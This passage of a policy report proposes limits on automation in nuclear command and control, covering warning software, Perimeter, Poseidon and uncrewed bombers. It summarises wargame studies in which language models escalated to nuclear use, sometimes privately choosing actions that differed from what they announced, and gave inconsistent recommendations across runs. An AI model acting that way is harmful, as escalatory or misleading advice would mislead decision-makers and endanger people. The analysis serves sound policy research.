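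It would not stay there in a crisis either. If the chance of attack rose to 1 day in 1,000 and nothing else changed, the same alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. But if unusual military activity also raised the false-alarm rate to 1 day in 100, the figure would fall to about 9 per cent. Engineers can measure how a radar performs, but they have no good way to measure how likely an enemy is to attack today, so somebody has to judge it. A machine that produces a probability of attack has that judgement built in, whether or not its users notice.

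The illustration treats each day as independent, but real faults often repeat. The rising moon would have kept triggering false warnings in Greenland until somebody changed the system.

### Assessment

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet satellite alarm to be false, and he had the authority to act on doubts that the satellites could not register. Schwartz and Horowitz think the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had passed the warning on. An automatic link from the satellites to the leadership would have bypassed him.

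A drafter should hesitate before copying his position exactly, because an officer who can hold back a false warning can also hold back a true one, and the leaders would then lose minutes without knowing it. It would be better for the officer to send the warning up with any doubts attached, and to have a second type of sensor to consult. Scepticism should be part of the job, so that it does not depend on who is on duty.

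A sceptical duty officer would have been little help against the bias in VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, who draw on a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

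VRYAN did not launch or control weapons, so neither a ban on automated launch nor a rule on autonomous weapons would have covered it. Requiring a person to approve its output would have helped little, because the people reading the output shared the assumptions of those who had chosen the data, and the program's calculations reflected suspicions they already held. It is uncertain how much VRYAN added to the scare, since leaders who feared an attack might have raised readiness anyway.

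A limit on assessment could therefore have three parts:

- A machine may not declare that an attack is under way, and no threat score may change the readiness of nuclear forces without a person's decision.
- Duty officers must have access to the data from each sensor separately, and must record a view of those data before they see the software's conclusion.
- People outside the warning organisation must review what data go into any model that estimates an adversary's intentions.

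There may not be time to record a view first when a missile is minutes away. A state could shorten the step in those cases, but that is when a mistake matters most. Outside review reduces secrecy, and intelligence agencies would resist it.

These rules fail if officers formally comply but still defer to the system in practice. This can be tested by giving them simulated false alarms during exercises and counting how many they reject, perhaps as part of a fail-safe review. The result will probably overstate how many false alarms they would reject on an ordinary night, because officers who suspect an exercise will be more sceptical. The simulated alarms should also run on a physically separate system, because in 1979 exercise data entered NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm.

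### Advice

Advice is harder to limit because it has no clear starting point. An assistant might ask a language model to summarise intelligence on an enemy leader, or a planner might use one to draft options that a president sees years later. Two studies from 2026 tested how such models behave on nuclear questions, and their results at first seem very different.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a paper from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran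 from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes turned a chosen action into a more escalatory one.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated less severe choices by GPT-5.2. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

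Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference. The result is still worrying for anyone who wants to test a model in calm conditions and then use it when a president has less than ten minutes to decide.

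The scoring makes it hard to apply the headline figures to the real world. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore moved a player towards defeat, and a human who understood those rules might also have used nuclear weapons often. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

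Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by two specialists in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the situation was framed. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time and a nuclear threat between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

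Part of the gap between the studies exists because they counted different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, so if the choices were independent, even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would give a 47 per cent chance of at least one use per game, still far below 95 per cent. The scoring, the interaction between opponents, and the different models and options probably account for much of the rest.

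The more useful finding for a drafter is that the models answered inconsistently. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, although only the order of the options changed. For 24 per cent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw only one run would not know that the next might have produced the opposite recommendation.

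The share of nuclear threats or use also varied by country. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent when North Korea sought advice and about 10 per cent when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often.

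Simulations like these can reveal that a model's advice changes with a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt, but they can't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis or whether a leader would listen. Neither study gave the advice to a person, and Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with the models' answers. The results also apply only to the versions tested, so a military would have to repeat the tests on its own configured system.

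This evidence supports banning AI systems from recommending or ranking nuclear options during a live decision. Software could still answer factual questions, such as which weapons are available or how long they would take to arrive. The ban seems to have little downside at present. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and officers already have prepared options to brief. Someone who expects future models to find peaceful ways out of a crisis that people miss would see a larger downside. They could test that expectation in exercises without including the model in the real conference.

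Staff could easily break the ban by accident, because a recommendation that a model drafted can reach the president under an officer's name. A second provision should therefore require staff to identify machine-generated material in nuclear plans and briefings, and to run any model several times, with the options in different orders, before they rely on it. They should report any disagreement between the runs along with the answer. Testing models under deadlines and with different countries in the leading role would catch more of the problems that the two studies found.

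### Transmission of the order

The case for automation is strongest in transmission, because rerouting an order around damage does not influence the president's decision. The limit should forbid software from originating an order, changing its contents or approving it without the authorised person's codes, but should not restrict automated routing, encryption and error correction.

The remaining danger comes from hackers, who might forge an order or block a genuine one. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, showed that disconnecting a system from the internet does not make it safe. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A communications upgrade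 can therefore weaken stability if it leads adversaries to think they could disable retaliation.

A drafter also has to decide what a system should do when it loses contact with the country's leaders. An enemy can prevent retaliation by cutting communications if crews do nothing without orders, but if silence counts as evidence that the leaders are dead, a technical fault can help to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with this problem.

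### Perimeter and the launch decision

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. Published accounts generally agree on the sequence. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found signs of one, it checked for a working link to the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* adds that the system would shut down if the link still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.

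If the link was dead, Perimeter transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That might be a senior official or a junior officer in his twenties. If that person decided to launch, command missiles would set off an attack with the remaining weapons.

Sources disagree about that last human step. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, says that the bunker officers were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply and that the system "wasn't fully automatic". He also describes a debate over whether such officers would deliberate or simply follow their drill. But Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, points to declassified interviews with former Soviet officials that raise the possibility of full automation. Some of those interviewed doubted that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

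RAND, an American research organisation, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership. Hoffman's version fits this description, since an officer in a bunker is not national leadership. The account in which a person takes the last step has more support, although the descriptions may all come from the same few former officials. Nobody outside Russia can settle the matter from public sources.

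Even on Hoffman's account, whether a limit permitted Perimeter would depend on its wording. A rule that required only "a human in the loop" would permit it, because the machine could not launch without the officer. But the machine determined whether a nuclear attack had taken place and whether the leadership was gone, and the officer had little means of checking either. He could have refused to launch, but he lacked the information needed to judge whether he should. A rule that required human control in the fuller sense would therefore probably prohibit the system.

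The launch limit needs to specify when the human decision takes place. Schwartz and Horowitz note that people would still design an automated launch system, activate it and possibly be able to override it. A government could claim that activating the system at the start of a crisis was the human decision, even if the missiles launched a week later. Suitable wording would be: "No nuclear weapon may be launched or released unless an authorised person, after the event that prompts its use, decides on that use and takes an action without which the launch cannot proceed." This rules out an automatic countdown to launch that officers can only cancel. It does not restrict missile guidance, which operates after the launch.

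A further sentence could cover silence from leaders: "No sensor reading, loss of contact or expiry of a timer may count as that decision, or transfer the authority to make it." The ban on transfer would forbid Perimeter even with an officer in the bunker. It would still allow leaders to delegate authority to other people in advance, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Delegation has dangers, including rogue or mistaken officers, but a rule on autonomy is the wrong place to deal with them.

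If a ban on automatic transfer led Russia to give up a backup such as Perimeter without replacing it, its leaders might feel more need to launch on warning. Hoffman says that Perimeter was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing Soviet leaders by giving them more time, since they could wait out an uncertain warning if retaliation was assured. According to Smith, Bruce Blair revealed the first details only in 1993, which fits the idea that the system was meant to reassure the leaders themselves. In a negotiation, a drafter should hold firm on the ban on machine launch but be prepared to give up the words about transfer.

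### The case for automated retaliation

In 2019 the American deterrence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own automated response system, based on AI. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond. A first strike might cripple American NC3 before the president could give an order. An adversary would gain nothing by killing the leadership if it knew that a machine would retaliate anyway.

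The concern about command is reasonable, and an assured response does discourage an attack on command. But the argument combines two problems that need different solutions. Retaliation after the leaders are dead does not have to be fast. Perimeter's reported design allowed up to an hour for the situation to become clearer, and deputies in several protected places could make the decision instead of a machine. Speed matters if the aim is to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed, and a machine could do that only by acting on warning of an attack instead of waiting for its effects.

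A machine that acted on warning alone could launch in response to any false alarm. In the illustration above, an automatic system with no human check would have a 31 per cent chance of launching by mistake within ten years, compared with about a 0.4 per cent chance of a real attack. These figures are invented, and real systems could do better or worse, but no plausible gain in deterrence justifies a chance of mistaken launch far higher than the chance of a real attack.

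A machine that waited for nuclear explosions would be much harder to fool, though not impossible. RAND includes a false indication from Dead Hand among three pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict between the United States and Russia. An attacker might also try to imitate the signals, creating a route to catalytic escalation. Speed makes all of these errors harder to correct, and a nuclear detonation can't be reversed. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value in minutes before the market recovered.

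Even analysts who favour AI elsewhere in nuclear forces reject automated launch. Cox and Williams think that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, but they insist on a human in the loop for targeting and use because accountable people should make the moral judgement. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recommends stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection. Poorer states are less able to afford such forces, but the United States already has missile submarines, so its case for automation is weak.

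### Threats that are credible because they are dangerous

A state might also automate launch to coerce others. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, which removes the leader's chance to back down. Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

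Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them.

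In one version of the explicit threat, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia had switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if its sensors detected the forbidden action. Each member of the public saw one version, chosen at random, and the MPs saw both in random order. Participants estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use and said whether they would support taking the forbidden action.

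| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross Russia's line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Lower: support for crossing it fell by about 9 points |

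The second experiment used milder wording and no longer told participants that a computer would make the final decision. The effect on belief persisted, which makes it more convincing. Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, since nobody can bargain with it, or that automation gave them an easier excuse for backing down. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

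Making the threat explicit had some large effects even without automation. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after either explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased public support for British military spending and reduced support for disarmament, which would harm the coercer later.

In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 percentage points. That perceived risk ought to discourage a government from building such a system, but it may also be part of the system's advantage, because it could frighten an opponent into giving way. The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents, so there is little evidence that this fear would sway actual decision-makers.

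The experiments also skipped a difficult step by telling participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to persuade its adversary that the system was on without revealing the software, and it would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a reasonable chance that the machine exists might make the adversary consider backing down. Answering a survey is also very different from making a cabinet decision in a war.

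The finding gives drafters a reason to ban automated launch by agreement, because some governments may see an advantage in it that good engineering would only increase. It also suggests that the limit should forbid states from threatening automated nuclear launch as well as from building the means, because a system for coercion, unlike a secret backup for retaliation, has to be advertised. Other states could then detect a violation from the threat itself, even if inspectors never found the software.

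## Set the limit for uncrewed carriers of nuclear weapons

Requiring people to make launch decisions leaves open how far a nuclear weapon may travel without them. An uncrewed bomber that needed a commander's code to release its weapon would meet that requirement, but the bomb could spend days in the air with nobody near it.

### Why a patrol differs from a launch

Nuclear missiles are also uncrewed, but a state launches them only once it has decided to strike. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that a government could send out a drone bomber as a warning or to position it for a later attack. The weapon would leave guarded territory far more often than anyone considered using it.

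A government that sends uncrewed aircraft on patrol with nuclear weapons delegates custody of those weapons to radio links and onboard software, which then control where the weapons go, whether they stay out of other countries' airspace and whether they come back. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the government has effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war, but that is too strong if the weapons cannot work without a commander's code. Custody is still a large part of nuclear surety, the assurance that nuclear weapons are safe, secure and under authorised control. A crew can overrule a faulty autopilot or land at the nearest friendly base. Depp and Scharre conclude that surety requires direct physical control by people until the moment they decide to strike.

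Taken literally, that standard would also rule out missile silos, since launch crews work in separate control centres. But a silo stays in one guarded place on home territory, so the limit should apply only to platforms that move. The limit should also refer to "uncrewed" rather than "autonomous" platforms, so that it covers remotely piloted bombers, which become dangerous when their links fail.

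### How control could fail

The US military has lost contact with drones before. In 2011 operators lost their link to an RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan, and the aircraft came down in Iran. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. Designers can program an aircraft to fly home when the link fails, but this requires working navigation and controls. Whatever broke the link may have damaged those systems too. A jammer, for example, could block satellite positioning along with the control signal.

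Iran obtained sensitive American technology when it recovered an RQ-170 drone, and whoever recovered a nuclear-armed drone would also obtain a warhead. A good lock on the warhead would probably stop them from detonating it, but not from studying it, removing the nuclear material or showing it on television. The owner would then have to choose between leaving the weapon there and attacking another country's territory to destroy it.

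Hackers can attack the computers on any modern bomber, but a crew can disable a compromised system by hand. On an uncrewed aircraft, the hacker might keep control. Horowitz and colleagues describe several ways to break in, including through the radio link, physical access to the aircraft and malicious code in ground staff's maintenance software. Removing the link and making the aircraft fully autonomous would prevent only some of these attacks, and the owner could no longer recall the aircraft. In the worst case, a hijacker could use the aircraft to provoke escalation between nuclear-armed states (catalytic escalation), though Horowitz and colleagues consider this less likely.

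A vehicle that chose its own target could also hit the wrong one in a strike that people had deliberately ordered, perhaps even in a country that was not in the war. Such an error would matter most in a limited nuclear exchange, where each side tries to judge from the other's targets how far it intends to go.

Small risks add up when patrols are routine. Keeping one drone in the air all year on 80-hour flights takes about 110 flights, or 2,200 over 20 years. If one flight in 10,000 ended in a lost aircraft, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of losing at least one nuclear-armed aircraft in that time would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²²⁰⁰, or about 20 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one flight in 220,000, and engineers would need roughly 660,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

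Crewed bombers crash too, so a government that wanted to relax a limit on uncrewed patrols would have to show how the crash rates of crewed and uncrewed aircraft compare. Even a very low rate would not reassure a neighbouring state, because it can't see whether a stray drone's weapon is locked.

### The case for nuclear-armed drones

The main attraction of uncrewed aircraft is endurance. B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. Horowitz and colleagues expect that drones refuelled in the air could stay up for several days, until they ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. If the patrol area is eight hours' flight from base, a 40-hour mission leaves 24 hours on patrol and an 80-hour mission leaves 64. Covering the area for a week would take seven of the shorter missions or three of the longer ones.

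Aircraft that are already flying survive an attack on their bases, so their owner is under less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. Leaders could also move the aircraft forward to show resolve and pull them back to calm a crisis. Crewed bombers can do this too, but for shorter periods at a time.

Drones may cost less than crewed bombers and fly further, which would appeal to the poorer nuclear-armed states. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that cheap aircraft would survive well against air defences. They also suggest that a regime that feared a coup might prefer drones, because a small group of trusted people could control them without relying on many officers.

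Missile submarines already give the richer nuclear powers a force that is hard to destroy, so nuclear-armed drones would add little to their security. A state without such submarines would gain more from the drones and lose more from a ban. But an aircraft that patrols close enough to strike quickly gives its target less warning. It may reduce one government's fear of a first strike while increasing the other's, which weakens the argument that these patrols would be stabilising.

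Interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft is hard to measure. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. SIPRI (2026) includes Chinese drones such as the GJ-11 combat aircraft in an account of AI in China's "nuclear and nuclear-related systems". That category also includes radars and satellites, so the listing is weak evidence that China plans to put nuclear weapons on drones.

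### American practice and the B-21

The B-21 Raider, a bomber the United States is building, will carry nuclear weapons and should eventually be able to fly some missions without a crew. Air Force statements have consistently favoured keeping people on board for nuclear missions. According to a 2013 Air Force report, nuclear strike by remotely piloted aircraft might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and the service might not consider it even with them. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the command responsible for nuclear bombers, said of the B-21's nuclear role, "I like the man in the loop".

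Rand introduced that remark with "If you had to pin me down", so he was expressing a preference, not a binding policy. In 2024, Depp and Scharre said the same of the military's position as a whole. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It could keep that promise with an uncrewed bomber that waited for the president's order. The same may be true of the Navy's large uncrewed undersea vehicles, which could carry weapons.

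Depp and Scharre therefore want the Department of Defense to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable uncrewed platforms". Weapon designers would then know what to leave out. The declaration might also influence other states. As a precedent, Depp and Scharre cite the American decision to renounce antisatellite weapons that create debris. They want the United States to seek agreement with the other nuclear powers after making the declaration. The United States would give up little, because its officers do not want the capability. For the same reason, Russia or China might see the pledge as a small concession.

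Scharre and Depp's proposal had not become a diplomatic priority two years later. When War on the Rocks asked them in 2026 to revisit their arguments, they said the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and office work, and giving nuclear uses less priority. They welcomed China's agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, but regarded it as a first step.

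*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, recommended that the two presidents reaffirm this commitment and have experts work out what it means in practice. It did not propose a ban on nuclear-armed drones. The expert talks would be a natural place to propose one, since the two governments could agree on human control over nuclear use and still disagree about whether drones may carry nuclear weapons on patrol.

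### What kind of weapon Poseidon is

The wording of such a ban determines whether it covers Russia's Poseidon, a torpedo more than 20 metres long. The ban Depp and Scharre propose covers only recoverable platforms, so it would not cover Poseidon, which counts as a delivery vehicle because it does not come back. Yet they describe Poseidon as an uncrewed platform that Russia could in principle send on patrol, and use it as evidence that other states may take risks the United States would not.

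Several commentators think Poseidon could wait at sea. The Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that it could stay motionless on combat duty in the ocean and start its mission on receiving a signal, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. William Alberque, a former NATO and American arms-control official, thinks it could in theory remain at sea for long periods, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, which summarises reporting by the Telegraph. Russia has reportedly developed a seabed launcher for it. None of this is an official statement of how Russia would use the weapon.

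The Seabed Treaty of 1971, to which Russia is a party, bars states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. A launcher fixed there would be hard to reconcile with the treaty, though the ban probably doesn't cover a vehicle that hovers above the bottom.

Poseidon's degree of autonomy is also uncertain. A Russian press report from 2016 suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this and expects it to follow simple, fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could select its own targets.

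### A weapon that takes days to arrive

Poseidon would take far longer than a ballistic missile to reach its target. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to cover the 2,900 nautical miles from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. From the Barents Sea, about 4,000 nautical miles away, it would need 57 hours.

Published speeds vary. Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025) give an alleged maximum of about 110 kilometres an hour, or 59 knots, in *On the Horizon*, a CSIS collection. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives a speed of up to 100 knots. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* reports that the real speed on a wartime mission could be much lower, because noise at high speed might give the weapon away to NATO's sonar. The table includes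 an invented quiet speed of 25 knots to show how that would change the timing.

| Start of a direct route to New York | 25 knots (invented) | 59 knots | 70 knots | 100 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda (750 nautical miles) | 30 hours | 13 hours | 11 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Denmark Strait (2,900 nautical miles) | 116 hours | 49 hours | 41 hours | 29 hours |
| Barents Sea (4,000 nautical miles) | 160 hours | 67 hours | 57 hours | 40 hours |

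A war could end while a Poseidon was still on its way. If Russia launched one from the Denmark Strait and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire 20 hours later, the weapon, traveling at 70 knots, would reach New York 21 hours into the ceasefire unless someone stopped it. Russia could tell the Americans where to look, but they might not find it in time, or might suspect a trick. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a Poseidon that nobody could recall would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to the war.

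The ability to recall an uncrewed carrier would help, but it may not work for Poseidon because radio signals travel poorly through seawater and Poseidon may operate as deep as 1,000 metres. A recall channel could also give a hacker a way in or transmit a false instruction.

A weapon that takes two days to arrive helps stability in one way. It is useless for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles, so its owner has little to gain by using it first. This changes if the weapon can wait near its target. A Poseidon travelling at 70 knots would cover 50 nautical miles in about 43 minutes. Alberque suggests that Poseidon's targets could include the bases of American, British and French nuclear submarines. A Poseidon waiting near one of those bases could threaten the submarines in port, so the United States and its allies would have reason to fear a first strike.

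Horowitz and colleagues judge that Poseidon would improve Russia's own security only marginally, because a torpedo can't reach command centres or missile fields far inland. If it could reliably evade defences, Russian leaders might still feel surer of their second-strike capability and worry less about American missile defences. Poseidon might matter more at sea, they think, where Russian leaders could be more tempted to use a nuclear weapon against a fleet. They leave open whether that would frighten opponents into restraint or lead them to respond in kind.

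### Testing and deployment in 2025 and 2026

Official Russian statements describe Poseidon as nearly ready. In late October 2025 President Putin claimed that a submarine had launched it using its booster engine and that its reactor had then run for a certain time. A launch and a reactor start fall well short of demonstrating an ocean crossing. In July 2026 he said that Russia was moving towards finishing the work and putting Poseidon on combat duty, according to *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

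Similar announcements have come before. According to *2M39 Posejdon*, an article on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, Poseidon was supposedly close to operational readiness in 2019, and the date has slipped several times since.

The submarine meant to carry the Poseidon is also late. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that the Khabarovsk should have entered service in 2020 but left the shipyard for its first sea trials on 17 August 2026. He relied on Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six Poseidons. According to El Cronista, it still has to pass its tests before the navy accepts it. For now, the Belgorod is the only other submarine that can launch the weapon, according to Il Giornale's *Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon*.

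Trials of Poseidon were continuing at the end of October 2026, a year after the test that Putin announced. Experts interviewed by Izvestia expected the navy to receive the Khabarovsk within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030. Russia might be able to fire one from the Belgorod in an emergency, but regular patrols seem to be some way off. A limit on how Russia deploys Poseidon could therefore still take effect before those patrols begin.

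The weapon's performance is much less certain than its schedule. Sutton considers much of the published information exaggerated or too speculative, and estimates of the warhead's yield run from 2 to 100 megatons. Richard Connolly of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, thinks Russia does not have many Poseidons and would use them only in a doomsday scenario, after a general nuclear war had begun. If he is right, Poseidon's travel time matters less for preventing a war than whether Russia lets it wait at sea beforehand.

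### Four draft limits

Each of the four limits below would address a different failure. The table applies them to a drone bomber on patrol, to Poseidon and to the ballistic missiles that nuclear powers already have.

| Draft limit | Drone bomber on patrol | Poseidon | Existing ballistic missiles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | An owner could call a loitering vehicle a one-way weapon |
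| No nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle that can loiter | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed | "Can loiter" is hard to define, and Russia would have to give up a weapon |
| No autonomous target selection | Allowed if people choose the target | Allowed against fixed targets, doubtful against ships | Allowed | Does nothing about lost, captured or hijacked weapons |
| Mandatory recall | Allowed with a recall link | Allowed only with a recall link | Forbidden without an exemption | The link can fail, and enemies can jam or imitate it |

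The ban on recoverable platforms is the easiest to apply, because it clearly covers any aircraft with landing gear or vessel that returns to port. The ban would stop the patrols that Depp and Scharre worry about, and it fits what American officers say they prefer. But a designer could evade it by building an aircraft without landing gear that can circle for a week and calling it a missile.

A ban on vehicles that can loiter would close that gap, but it would lead to a dispute about what "can" means, since even a cruise missile with spare fuel can fly in circles for a while. Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, might also count because its range is theoretically unlimited, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Russia would then have to scrap two weapons that Putin has personally promoted for years, while the United States would give up nothing it has built, so Moscow seems to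 have little reason to agree.

A rule limiting conduct rather than capability would avoid most of this. It would forbid a state to send out an uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear weapon before someone has ordered a strike. Russia could keep Poseidon on board a crewed submarine and launch it in a nuclear war, but could not leave it waiting in the ocean. But Russia could break the rule quickly and perhaps secretly, since it would not have to change the weapon.

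The limit on target selection would require governments to give up little and would prevent some terrible errors. It should allow a weapon to steer towards or confirm a target that a person chose, but forbid it to substitute another. The limit is difficult to apply to ships. Putin has said that Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups, but a ship moving at 25 knots could travel more than 1,000 nautical miles during a 41-hour approach. The weapon would have to receive updates on the way or search for the ship by itself, in which case it might mistake another vessel for its target.

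Mandatory recall would do the most to help end a war. A drafter would have to exempt ballistic missiles, which no one can recall, perhaps by applying the rule only to vehicles that take more than three hours to reach their targets. The rule would also have to specify what a vehicle does when it receives no signal, which raises the always/never dilemma again. If the vehicle carries on, jamming defeats the recall, but if it stops, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming it, which a state that depends on it for retaliation would not accept.

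Repeated attempts would help with some failures. Suppose a vehicle checks for a recall message every six hours on a 41-hour journey and has an even chance of receiving it each time. The chance that at least one of the six attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent. This holds only if the attempts fail independently. Repetition does not help if the receiver is broken or the command centre has been lost.

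### Wording for the limit

The most promising combination is the ban on recoverable platforms, the rule against sending weapons out before a strike order, and the limit on target selection. Two sentences could cover all three:

- "No state may place a nuclear weapon on a mobile uncrewed platform designed to return."
- "No uncrewed vehicle may carry a nuclear weapon away from a crewed platform, or from a guarded site on its owner's territory, until an authorised person has ordered its use against a target that a person has chosen, and the vehicle may not substitute another target."

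The first sentence would also forbid moving nuclear weapons by driverless truck or cargo drone, which seems right because the risks of loss and capture are the same. The second would forbid a launcher on the seabed. Neither would affect missiles in silos or on crewed submarines, bombers and vehicles.

This limit would probably make nuclear war less likely. It would prevent accidents and misread patrols in peacetime and in a crisis, when war can still be avoided, and it would take away few capabilities that any state now relies on. The strongest reason for doubt is that a state with vulnerable forces and no missile submarines might respond by keeping its missiles on higher alert. A review clause could help win that state's agreement by letting the parties reconsider the limit's first sentence together if conventional drones built up a long record of safe flights.

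A rule requiring that slow weapons be recallable would be worth adding, but a negotiator should give it up before giving up the ban on patrols. The recall rule would matter mainly after a nuclear war had begun, and it would work only if a signal could reach a weapon deep under water.

The B-21 could comply with both sentences if the first also covered aircraft that can fly with or without a crew, and required them to have a crew whenever they carried a nuclear weapon. But other governments would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a particular aircraft had a crew or a nuclear weapon on board.

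## Separate nuclear from conventional platforms

An adversary may know where a dual-capable aircraft or missile is without knowing whether it carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, a problem specialists call warhead ambiguity. Entanglement is a broader term for the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, including the satellites and communications that serve both. Separating these forces would make a government less likely to mistake a conventional operation for a nuclear one. However, it would also cost money and reduce flexibility, and it could show an attacker which missiles to destroy first.

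### Vehicles that carry either warhead

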